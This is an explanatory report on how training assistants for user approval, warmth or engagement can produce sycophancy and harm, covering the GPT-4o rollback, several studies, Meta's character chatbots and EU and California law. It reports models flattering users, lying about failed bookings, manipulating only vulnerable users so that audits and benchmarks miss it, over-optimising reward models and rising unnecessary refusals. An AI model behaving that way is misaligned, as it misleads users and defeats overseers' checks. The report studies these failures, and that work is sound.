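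The company often tests such changes one at a time before combining them, which can miss a problem that only the combination causes. Suppose the original reward scores a frank reply 0.2 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes moves 15% of the total weight to a signal that scores the flattering reply 0.4 points higher. With one change, the frank reply still scores higher by 0.85 × 0.2 − 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.11. With all three, the flattering reply scores higher by 0.07.

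OpenAI's explanation is of this kind, but the company states some parts of it much more firmly than others:

| Claim | How OpenAI puts it |
|---|---|
| The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic | As a fact |
| The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data | As a fact |
| Together, the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check | "We believe" |
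| User feedback amplified the shift | "Likely" |
| Each change contributed once OpenAI combined them | "May have", in an early assessment |
| Memory makes sycophancy worse | In some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

Before the launch, offline tests generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. OpenAI's A/B tests compare models by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. The training had rewarded some of the same clicks, so the test partly measured the training target again, which makes its result less reassuring. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but its launch process included no test for sycophancy.

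The most independent evidence came from expert testers, some of whom said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although none formally flagged sycophancy. OpenAI launched anyway because users had responded well, and now calls that decision wrong. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

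OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. These commitments don't include ending the use of thumbs-up data as a reward.

The difference between the updated model and the restored one shows that the update as a whole changed the assistant's behaviour. To show how much the thumbs-up data contributed, OpenAI would have to train the same update without it and publish the comparison. The company documented a gap between users' approval and its own standards for good behaviour. Harm to users is plausible, but nobody measured it, and OpenAI published no data on how users fared.

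### Whether people approve of advice that flatters them

OpenAI's explanation assumes that users reward agreement even when it doesn't help them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a real conflict with another person and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned them to a version that endorsed their actions or one that disapproved. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales:

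| Outcome | Sycophantic minus disapproving version |
|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.46 |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.45 |
| Intention to use it again | +0.61 |

In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply, and the effects on their judgement were larger. Sycophantic replies made them feel more in the right, by 2.07 and 1.55 points, and less willing to make amends, by 1.34 and 1.04 points. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

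These results show that people can prefer advice that leaves them less willing to apologise. But because there was no neutral version, it is unclear whether the sycophantic chatbot made people less willing or the disapproving one made them more willing. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often read neutral replies as approval. The three-week trial of sycophantic assistants did include a neutral version, which compared favourably with the sycophantic one.

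Willingness to apologise is also an imperfect measure of benefit. In the imagined conflicts, voters on the online forum Reddit had judged the person to be in the wrong, so an apology was arguably due. In the live chats, nobody heard the other person's side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues explain in their 2025 preprint that the live experiment asked about ambiguous conflicts so that people's beliefs could change. Some participants may well have been right, as the chatbot told them.

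The difference in perceived quality looks small, at about a third of a standard deviation judging by its confidence interval. A random rating from the sycophantic group would therefore be higher than one from the other group roughly 59% of the time. Unless another signal outweighs this slight preference, an assistant trained on such ratings can learn to flatter people much more often than that, because training favours the higher-scoring reply every time.

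The same study found that eleven existing models, including GPT-4o, endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of 2,000 cases where Reddit voters had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The researchers chose those cases so that the human rate was zero, which makes the gap larger than in ordinary advice. The zero rate also means that the paper's headline claim that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans" can't be an ordinary ratio. It is close to a plain average of the figures for three datasets (48, 51 and 47), and the last is just the models' own endorsement rate.

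### User ratings of risky conversations with Claude

People in an experiment may rate replies differently from people using an assistant for their own purposes. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined real use by having Claude models rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. The models rated each conversation for "disempowerment potential", the risk that it would lead the user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values.

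Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Claude usually created this risk by validating what users already believed, rather than by inventing falsehoods. Moderate or severe risk of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. In some relationship conversations, Claude wrote dozens of romantic messages that users apparently sent with little or no change.

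In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. This is consistent with users approving of conversations that don't benefit them, but topic could explain some of the difference. Users may rate a sympathetic reply about a partner more generously than code that doesn't run. Comparing risky and safe conversations on the same topic would be a fairer test.

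The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, as distinct from risk. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, and in 0.018%, signs that users had acted against their own values. Some users regretted sending messages Claude had written, saying things such as "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, since few people return to an assistant to report a regret.

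The check on the classifiers was lenient. Over 95% of Claude Opus 4.5's ratings fell within one level of a human rating, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. A classifier that always answered "mild" would pass that test for every conversation people didn't rate severe.

Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any particular model, because the mix of people who give feedback may have changed. The study didn't vary how Claude was trained, so it can't show that training on approval caused the risky replies. The researchers also tested a preference model, a type of reward model, on artificial prompts. Although it was trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes gave a higher score to the more disempowering reply. Training with such a model therefore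 wouldn't reliably discourage these replies. The researchers add that some people may want to defer to an assistant, in which case their ratings would reflect a stable wish and not just a momentary one.

### Training a model on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the training step directly. They used a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. In each round the model talked to simulated users, another language model decided whether each user would give a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and training made the approved replies more likely. Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful ways to win approval in four settings:

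- **Therapy-style chats.** It encouraged drug use, theft or violence when the user wanted encouragement.
- **Bookings.** When the booking tool failed, it claimed success or talked the user out of the trip.
- **Advice about trying something harmful.** It left out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead tended to enjoy it and gave better ratings.
- **Politics.** It agreed strongly with users' views, however extreme.

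The experiment shows what training does if some real people reward these replies. It doesn't measure how many would, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward them.

A model can learn to encourage harmful behaviour even when very few users reward it for doing so. In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users did. The model learned to identify these users from background details, such as being gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and behaved well with almost everyone else. If such a model gave harmful replies to all of these users and nobody else, its compliance rate on a representative sample would be 98%. An auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none of the harmful ones.

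Standard tests often missed the change. Scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks mostly stayed about the same, and they matched the original model's scores when only 2% of users were exploitable. Adding ordinary safety data, even as 75% of the training examples, did little to stop the harmful replies but made the model look safer on benchmarks. Using an LLM judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to catch.

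The causal evidence is strong within the simulation. Williams and colleagues compared the same model before and after training, and it treated users differently according to what those users rewarded. They also found harmful behaviour in larger Gemma-2 models, up to 27 billion parameters. But they tested 2024 models in exchanges of one or two turns. The experiment shows that training on approval can produce manipulation, but it doesn't show how often this happens in products with many other reward signals.

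### When warmth has a cost

Training an assistant to sound warmer can make it more agreeable and less useful, even without approval scores. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style with the same content, then trained five models to imitate the rewrites. They tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

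The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the original models, by an average of 7.4 percentage points, or about one extra mistake in every 13 questions. The gap was 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average on plain questions is below that range.

The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so training on new examples wasn't enough to cause the loss of accuracy. Four of the five warm models scored about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the loss of accuracy.

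Warmth itself may not be the problem. In one experiment with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the replies separately from the advice. A warm, human-like tone had no significant effect on whether people thought they were right or were willing to make amends, but whether the reply endorsed their actions had a large effect on both. The two studies are compatible because Cheng's team controlled what the warm replies said, while the models trained for warmth could change both what they said and how they said it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often avoid contradicting someone when they want to seem kind, so a model that learns warmth from human writing may learn to do the same.

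Other results suggest that the harm from making models warmer varies. Asking the original models to be warm, instead of training them to be, had smaller and less consistent effects. The accuracy gap didn't widen significantly when users expressed anger or happiness, and it narrowed to 5.2 points when they expressed admiration for the model. In a month-long trial, Kirk and colleagues found no detectable effect of relationship-seeking models on emotional health. A developer who wants a warmer assistant can check for a loss of accuracy by asking the old and new models the same factual questions, with and without a sentence such as "I'm feeling down today."

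### Meta's fifteen rounds of training for engagement

In some products, engagement is the stated goal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 versions of a model for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from a preference model trained on annotators' judgements of which of two replies was more engaging.

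Meta judged each new version by two measures over seven days. Breadth is the average share of the test's time periods in which a user engaged with the product. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. Depth alone can mislead. If 50 people chat for 10 minutes and another 50 for 2 minutes, the average is 6 minutes. If half of the lighter users then leave, the average rises by 22% to 7.3 minutes, though nobody chats for longer. Breadth would fall, so the two measures are more informative together.

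After the public launch, seven of eight new versions increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Meta assigned users to versions at random, so these tests show that the new models caused the gains. The gains may not have lasted, as the extra appeal of relationship-seeking models faded in Kirk's trial.

The exception, version 12, is a rare public example of a developer over-optimizing against its own reward model. A reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12's replies above its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons, beyond the usual range of 50% to 65%. A second reward model, trained on conversations with internal testers, scored them higher in only 43.7%. In live use, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. Meta then set a 65% limit on this win rate for later versions. It could detect the mistake because it measured engagement, its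 actual goal, after every update.

Among the many other qualities the company tracked, the most striking improvement was in instruction violations, such as a character adopting the wrong tone or dropping its assigned personality. These fell from 26.6% of replies in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, a reduction of 78%. On a broader set of conversations covering all 15 versions, they fell by 39.9%, from about 27% to 16%. Most of the larger fall came before the public launch, while annotators were labelling violations and rewriting bad replies. This shows that a quality can improve alongside engagement when a developer measures it and trains for it, but it isn't evidence that engagement training improves such qualities automatically.

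Several side effects appeared and then shrank. Unnecessary refusals rose above 30% on internal conversations in versions 5 and 6, then settled at around 20%. Emoji use jumped in versions 11 and 12. Meta reduced it by changing its training data and its instructions to annotators, but the share of replies with emojis was still about 3.4 times as high in version 15 as in version 1.

The reward may not have been the only cause of the emojis. In one experiment, Meta removed emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so they couldn't affect the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers concluded that the model being trained was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation and then amplifying it.

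Version 7 also scored lower than the general-purpose Llama model of the same size on a mathematics test (50.5% against 68.0%) and a coding test (66.6% against 86.0%). Users of a social chatbot may not care, and Meta wasn't trying to maximise these scores, but the fall illustrates that monitoring a quality doesn't protect it unless someone acts on the results.

Nie and colleagues describe the product as centred on "entertainment, social connections and well-being", but they list no measure of users' well-being. They measured positive sentiment in the model's replies, which rose from about 45% to 60%, but not in the people reading them. The 19.4% increase in depth could mean that people enjoyed the characters more, or that some users found it harder to stop. Their report contains no evidence that users benefited or were harmed.

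### How well the evidence supports OpenAI's explanation

The cases differ in what their designs can show:

| Case | What training optimised | What was measured separately | What got worse | Does the design show that optimisation caused it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Several rewards, including thumbs-up data | Testers' impressions | Sycophancy | The update caused it, but the part played by thumbs-up data is unknown |
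| Simulated approval | Simulated users' ratings | Harmful replies | Honesty and safety | Yes, in a simulation |
| Warmth training | Imitation of a warm style | Factual accuracy | Accuracy | Yes, but without an approval score |
| Sycophantic advice | Nothing, as the researchers set the behaviour | Users' judgement and willingness to make amends | Willingness to make amends | No, it shows the effect of sycophancy on users |
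| Claude conversations | Nothing varied | Risk of disempowerment | Risky replies became more common | No |
| Meta's social chatbots | Engagement | Reply quality and benchmarks | Mathematics and coding scores, and emoji use | Only for the gains in engagement |

OpenAI's claim that thumbs-up data can favour agreeable replies has good support. Cheng's participants rated sycophantic replies more highly, and Meta's researchers found a similar bias in their own users' clicks. People tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model trained to predict those clicks learns to favour flattery. Users also rarely give a thumbs-up to clarifying questions, even ones that lead to a better answer, so training on the same data discourages an assistant from asking them. Meta therefore used predicted clicks only to help choose training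 examples, not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

The simulated training shows that a model can exploit such a bias once it becomes a reward. The new signal may have had enough weight in April 2025 to cause most of the change, or memory, newer data and the other adjustments may have mattered more. OpenAI's explanation is probably right about the direction of the effect, but only the company has the data to estimate its size.

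## Using the measures in training, release decisions and law

In April 2025, OpenAI rewarded a model for thumbs-up clicks and then relied partly on the same kind of click to approve its release. A developer with a measure of emotional reliance can add it to the reward, set a limit on it during training, save it for a check before release, or track it afterwards. A measure that is good enough for one of these uses can be misleading in another.

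### Four uses of one measure

Suppose an LLM judge estimates the share of conversations in which an assistant encourages emotional reliance.

| Use | Reliability it needs | Validity it needs | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the reward | Modest for each reply, because random errors average out over many thousands | The judge must rank replies correctly, including kinds the model hasn't produced yet | The model learns wording that the judge misses |
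| Limit during training | High for the average over a batch of conversations | The measured rate must be accurate near the limit | The model keeps the average low but encourages reliance in a few users |
| Check before release | High enough to separate acceptable versions from unacceptable ones | The result must predict how real users fare, using evidence that training didn't use | The developer adjusts the model until a version passes |
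| Monitoring after release | Stable from month to month | The score must keep its meaning as users and topics change | The company changes the definition, or users avoid words that trigger a warning |

A limit during training is called a constraint. The training program maximises helpfulness as long as measured reliance stays below the limit, often by using a penalty that changes along the way:

training score = helpfulness − penalty × (measured reliance − limit)

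The program raises the penalty while reliance is above the limit and lowers it, to zero if necessary, while reliance is below the limit. If this works, no gain in helpfulness can make up for breaking the limit. But the model still learns from the judge's scores, so it can exploit the judge's mistakes as it could with an ordinary reward.

A constraint also requires an accurate estimate of how often the assistant encourages reliance. Suppose the judge catches 90% of the conversations that encourage reliance and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. An assistant that never encouraged reliance would still have a measured rate of 2%, and a measured limit of 3% would correspond to a true limit of about 1.1%. The same judge would still rank versions of the assistant correctly, which is all that a reward requires.

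The main danger in a release check is that a faulty version passes by luck. Suppose the limit is 3%, a new version's true rate is 4%, and the developer tests 500 conversations with a perfect judge. The version has about a 15% chance of passing. If the developer tests ten such versions, each on fresh conversations, there is about an 80% chance that at least one passes. With 5,000 conversations per test, a version with this fault would almost never pass. The developer should therefore set the test size and the number of attempts in advance.

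Monitoring can find problems that no test covered, but only after users have run into them. To separate the effect of an update from that of a holiday or a news story, a company can keep a random group of users on the old version for a while. It should also use different evidence at each stage, such as an LLM judge in training, clinicians before release and user surveys afterwards, because the blind spots of a single judge would affect all three stages.

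### How a weighted average hides a fall

Many developers combine several qualities into one score. In a hypothetical example, helpfulness counts for 80% of the score and the share of conversations that don't encourage reliance counts for 20%.

| Version | Helpfulness (0–100) | Conversations that encourage reliance | Weighted score | Within a 3% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 70 | 2% | 75.6 | Yes |
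| New version 1 | 78 | 10% | 80.4 | No |
| New version 2 | 74 | 2.5% | 78.7 | Yes |

New version 1 has the best weighted score, although it encourages reliance five times as often as the current model. New version 1 fails the constraint, so new version 2 is selected.

Changing the weights would help only in this case. If reliance counted for 40%, new version 2 would win, but new version 1 would win again if its helpfulness rose to 85. With fixed weights, a large enough gain in one quality can always make up for a loss in another. That is reasonable for speed and style, but not for harms that a developer has decided not to accept.

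Constraints also have weaknesses. Someone has to choose the limit, and a very strict one could make the assistant cold. An overall limit of 3% would allow the assistant to encourage reliance in most conversations with a small group of heavy users. Separate limits for the heaviest users and for other vulnerable groups would catch this, if the developer had enough data on each group.

### Ratings given after the consequences

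Each of these uses depends on measuring the right thing. A rating at the end of a chat partly reflects what the user expects to happen next, and the assistant can raise those expectations by exaggerating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to remove this incentive by showing raters the consequences first. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, and they tested it mainly on shopping advice:

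1. A shopper with a particular requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks the assistant about three products and decides whether to buy one.
2. A language model simulates what happens next. For example, the shopper finds out that the television doesn't have 8K resolution.
3. A rater who knows the outcome compares two such interactions and picks the better one.
4. Training makes the assistant more likely to behave as it did in the preferred interaction.

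Exaggeration no longer pays, because it leads to a bad purchase and the rater finds out.

Liang and colleagues trained two small Llama models, using a larger model to play both shoppers and raters. They measured "true utility" by scoring each shopper's decision. Buying nothing scored 0, buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1, and buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one. When they trained a model on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but true utility fell below zero. In one example, the model claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

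They then had 200 people shop with one of two assistants:

| Outcome | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on decisions to return the product | 64% | 23% |

A satisfaction survey at the end of the chat would have shown no meaningful difference between the assistants. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility only for the assistant trained with hindsight. A question that is useful for measuring an honest assistant can therefore be nearly worthless for a misleading one, so a developer who validates a survey on one model can't assume it works for the next.

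The human study covered only ten shopping scenarios, in which people chose from fixed questions and received answers written in advance. Each purchase had an outcome that anyone could check. When a user is deciding whether to resign, however, the simulator has to predict how the next few months of their life will go. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's errors give the assistant no incentive to mislead users, because the errors don't depend on what the assistant says. But the errors can still train it to give bad advice. If the simulator wrongly predicts that most people find a new job within a month, the assistant will learn to encourage resignations.

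The benefits extended beyond shopping, but unevenly. On one set of benchmarks, the average score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 0.44 to 0.50, but the sycophancy score fell only from 0.685 to 0.667.

### Short-term signs of later outcomes

Real outcomes are better evidence than simulated ones, but they take longer to collect. In their position paper on well-being, Anderson and colleagues propose following up with users who opt in, days or weeks later, to ask how they are doing. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate assistants, and then use them for training only where they had proved valid.

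They describe three training signals that link replies to their consequences, each requiring more resources than the last. The first scores single replies for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as whether a reply invites the user to consider someone else's perspective. The second uses a model to predict from an unfinished conversation how things will turn out. The third compares whole conversations by their outcomes, such as how much regret followed.

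They give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's romantic interest. "They're probably just busy" may be a good reply once, but repeating it over several weeks can delay an honest look at the situation. Scoring each reply separately would not penalise this.

Predicting a conversation's outcome can speed up training without changing its goal. After each turn, the program adds the change in the prediction to the reward. Suppose the prediction goes from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.5, and the program counts it as 0 once the conversation has ended. The additions are +0.2, −0.1 and −0.5, which come to −0.4. Any conversation that starts with a prediction of 0.4 gets the same total, so the additions don't affect which conversation earns the most. They only give the model earlier feedback. The main reward must still come from the real outcome. If the developer rewards the final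 prediction instead, the model can learn to raise the prediction without improving the outcome.

Developers can also use short-term indicators to compare two versions of an assistant. Suppose that, in past data, 20% of users who discussed a big decision with a friend within a week regretted the decision six months later, compared with 40% of those who didn't. If a new version raises the share who talk to a friend from 50% to 60%, the predicted regret rate falls from 30% to 28%.

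That prediction could be wrong in two ways. People who talk to friends may make better decisions anyway, in which case nudging others to do so won't help them. The new version may also affect regret in some other way. For example, if it makes users overconfident and this raises the regret rate by five percentage points in both groups, the actual overall rate will rise to 33%. A developer can trust an indicator only if past experiments measured both the indicator and the later outcome, and changes in the indicator predicted changes in the outcome.

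Mitchell and colleagues want developers to turn long-term measures into constraints or rewards. They suggest collecting preferences over longer periods, looking across conversations for patterns that come before a crisis, and adjusting the assistant's instructions when a user's risk passes a threshold. They also propose rewarding assistants based on psychological features of users' messages, such as signs that a user is losing skills.

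The last idea is the riskiest, because an assistant could learn to change how users write without improving their well-being. Mitchell and colleagues warn that many measures have a Western bias. Neither paper tests its proposals by training an assistant, so there is still no evidence that these methods improve users' well-being.

### Is it paternalistic to optimise well-being?

One objection to these proposals is that well-being has no agreed definition. A company that trains an assistant to increase well-being will impose some view of a good life on people who may not share it. For example, if the training data associate resignations with lower life satisfaction, the assistant might keep raising doubts with a user who has thought carefully about resigning and may not want to hear them.

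A related objection is that rewarding an assistant for a user's later state gives it an incentive to manipulate the user. For example, it could lower a user's regret score by helping them make a better decision or by persuading them afterwards that a bad decision was a good one, and persuading them might be easier.

Anderson and colleagues reply to the charge of paternalism by limiting their proposal to an optional mode. Users would choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks with them or challenges them. The assistant would briefly explain any disagreement in terms of the user's stated goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule the assistant or leave the mode. They also point out that existing assistants aren't neutral, because companies already optimise for satisfaction and engagement, with little outside scrutiny of the long-term effects on people.

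These replies answer the first objection better than the second. Choosing a mode gives users control over the assistant's role, but they can't easily resist an influence they haven't noticed. Anderson and colleagues accept that defaults and labels can steer people even when a mode is optional, and they recommend auditing those defaults and labels too. Users who most want agreement may be the least likely to choose a mode that challenges them.

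Constraints on an assistant's behaviour require much less agreement than a score for well-being. People who disagree about what makes a life go well may still agree that an assistant shouldn't discourage a user from seeing friends. Scoring the assistant's conduct instead of the user's feelings also reduces the incentive to manipulate those feelings.

### Emotion recognition in EU law

The law restricts who can measure emotions and how. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, states that there are "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of systems that infer emotions. It lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability among their shortcomings. Psychologists have found much the same problems with reading emotions from faces.

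The Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The July 2026 text reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* defines biometric data as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Concluding from a smile that someone is happy counts as emotion recognition, but noting that they are smiling doesn't. Pain and fatigue count as physical states, not emotions.

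Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, limit the ban to inferences from biometric data and give examples:

| Practice | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| A call centre tracks its employees' anger from their voices | Yes, unless it is only for personal training and can't affect their jobs |
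| A call centre tracks its customers' anger from their voices | No |
| An employer uses emotion recognition during recruitment | Yes |
| Someone privately uses a language-learning app that recognises emotions | No |
| A school requires students to use that app | Yes |
| A program infers emotion from the content of written text | No, because the text isn't biometric data |
| An employer infers emotions from how employees type | Yes |

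The Commission's text example concerns the tone of an article, not a private chat, but the same reasoning should apply to both. An employer could therefore use a language model to infer emotions from employees' typed messages without breaking this ban, but not from the rhythm of their typing. The ban depends on the type of data, not on how intrusive or accurate the inference is, even though a transcript of someone describing a panic attack can reveal far more than a raised voice.

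The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025. About a year after the ban took effect, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under the Act's list of prohibited practices.

Emotion recognition systems that the ban doesn't cover, such as a consumer assistant that reads a user's mood from their voice, count as high-risk. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, sets 2 December 2027 as the start date for the main high-risk requirements. Most systems already on the market by then will have to meet these requirements only if their design later changes significantly. Anyone who deploys an emotion recognition system must also notify the people exposed to it (introductory note to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June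 13, 2024*).

The Act exempts systems built and used only for scientific research, as well as testing before a product reaches the market. The testing exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, so a developer can't assume that it applies to an experiment on live users.

### California's count of crisis referrals

California's SB 243, as enacted in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to do some measurement. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must have a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. From 1 July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year and how they detect and respond to suicidal ideation. The reports can't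 include personal information about users.

The law also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation. It doesn't specify a questionnaire or classifier, or set a minimum accuracy. Operators can therefore adopt better methods as they are developed, but two companies could comply using very different detectors.

The number of referrals is hard to interpret without the detector's error rates. Suppose 1,000 of a service's million users express suicidal thoughts. A good detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, producing about 1,900 referrals. A poor one catches 50% and wrongly flags 1%, producing about 10,500. The service with the poor detector would appear to be helping over five times as many people, while missing half of those at risk. Operators could make their reports more useful by including their detectors' sensitivity and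 specificity.

### Consent to having chats scored

People who tell an assistant about a bad day may not expect the company to score their mood, keep the score or train on it. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, applies to personal data even when the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition don't cover text. It gives extra protection to health information, which could include an inference that someone is suicidal.

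The European Commission notes that the GDPR counts data as biometric only if they allow or confirm someone's unique identification, a condition the AI Act's definition doesn't include. A voice recording scored for anger could therefore involve biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that users can reveal more in free text than they agreed to share, even in anonymised records. For long studies they recommend dynamic consent, which lets people revise their choices during the study. Someone who agrees to mood scoring in January may feel differently after a divorce in March. A company could ask separately for permission to use a score in the current reply, in statistics, in research and in training, since agreeing to one doesn't imply agreeing to the others.

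Mitchell and colleagues also mention local differential privacy, which adds noise to each person's data before the company receives them. In a simple version, each user's device reports the true yes-or-no score 75% of the time and the opposite 25% of the time. The company can then estimate the overall rate:

true rate = (reported rate − 0.25) / 0.5

If 0.15% of users show signs of attachment, only about one "yes" in 220 comes from such a user, so a report reveals very little about any one person. But with a million users, the margin of error on the estimated rate is about 0.17 percentage points, which is larger than the rate itself. With 100 million users, it falls to about 0.017 points, so only a very large company could track rare problems this way.

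The same protection prevents the company from using these reports to help a particular user. An assistant responding to suicidal thoughts has to act on the conversation itself. It can do that without storing a score, and the company can ask for permission before keeping one. Asking will make the data less representative, but the company can estimate part of this bias by comparing users who agree with users who refuse, using information it already holds legitimately, such as how often they use the service.
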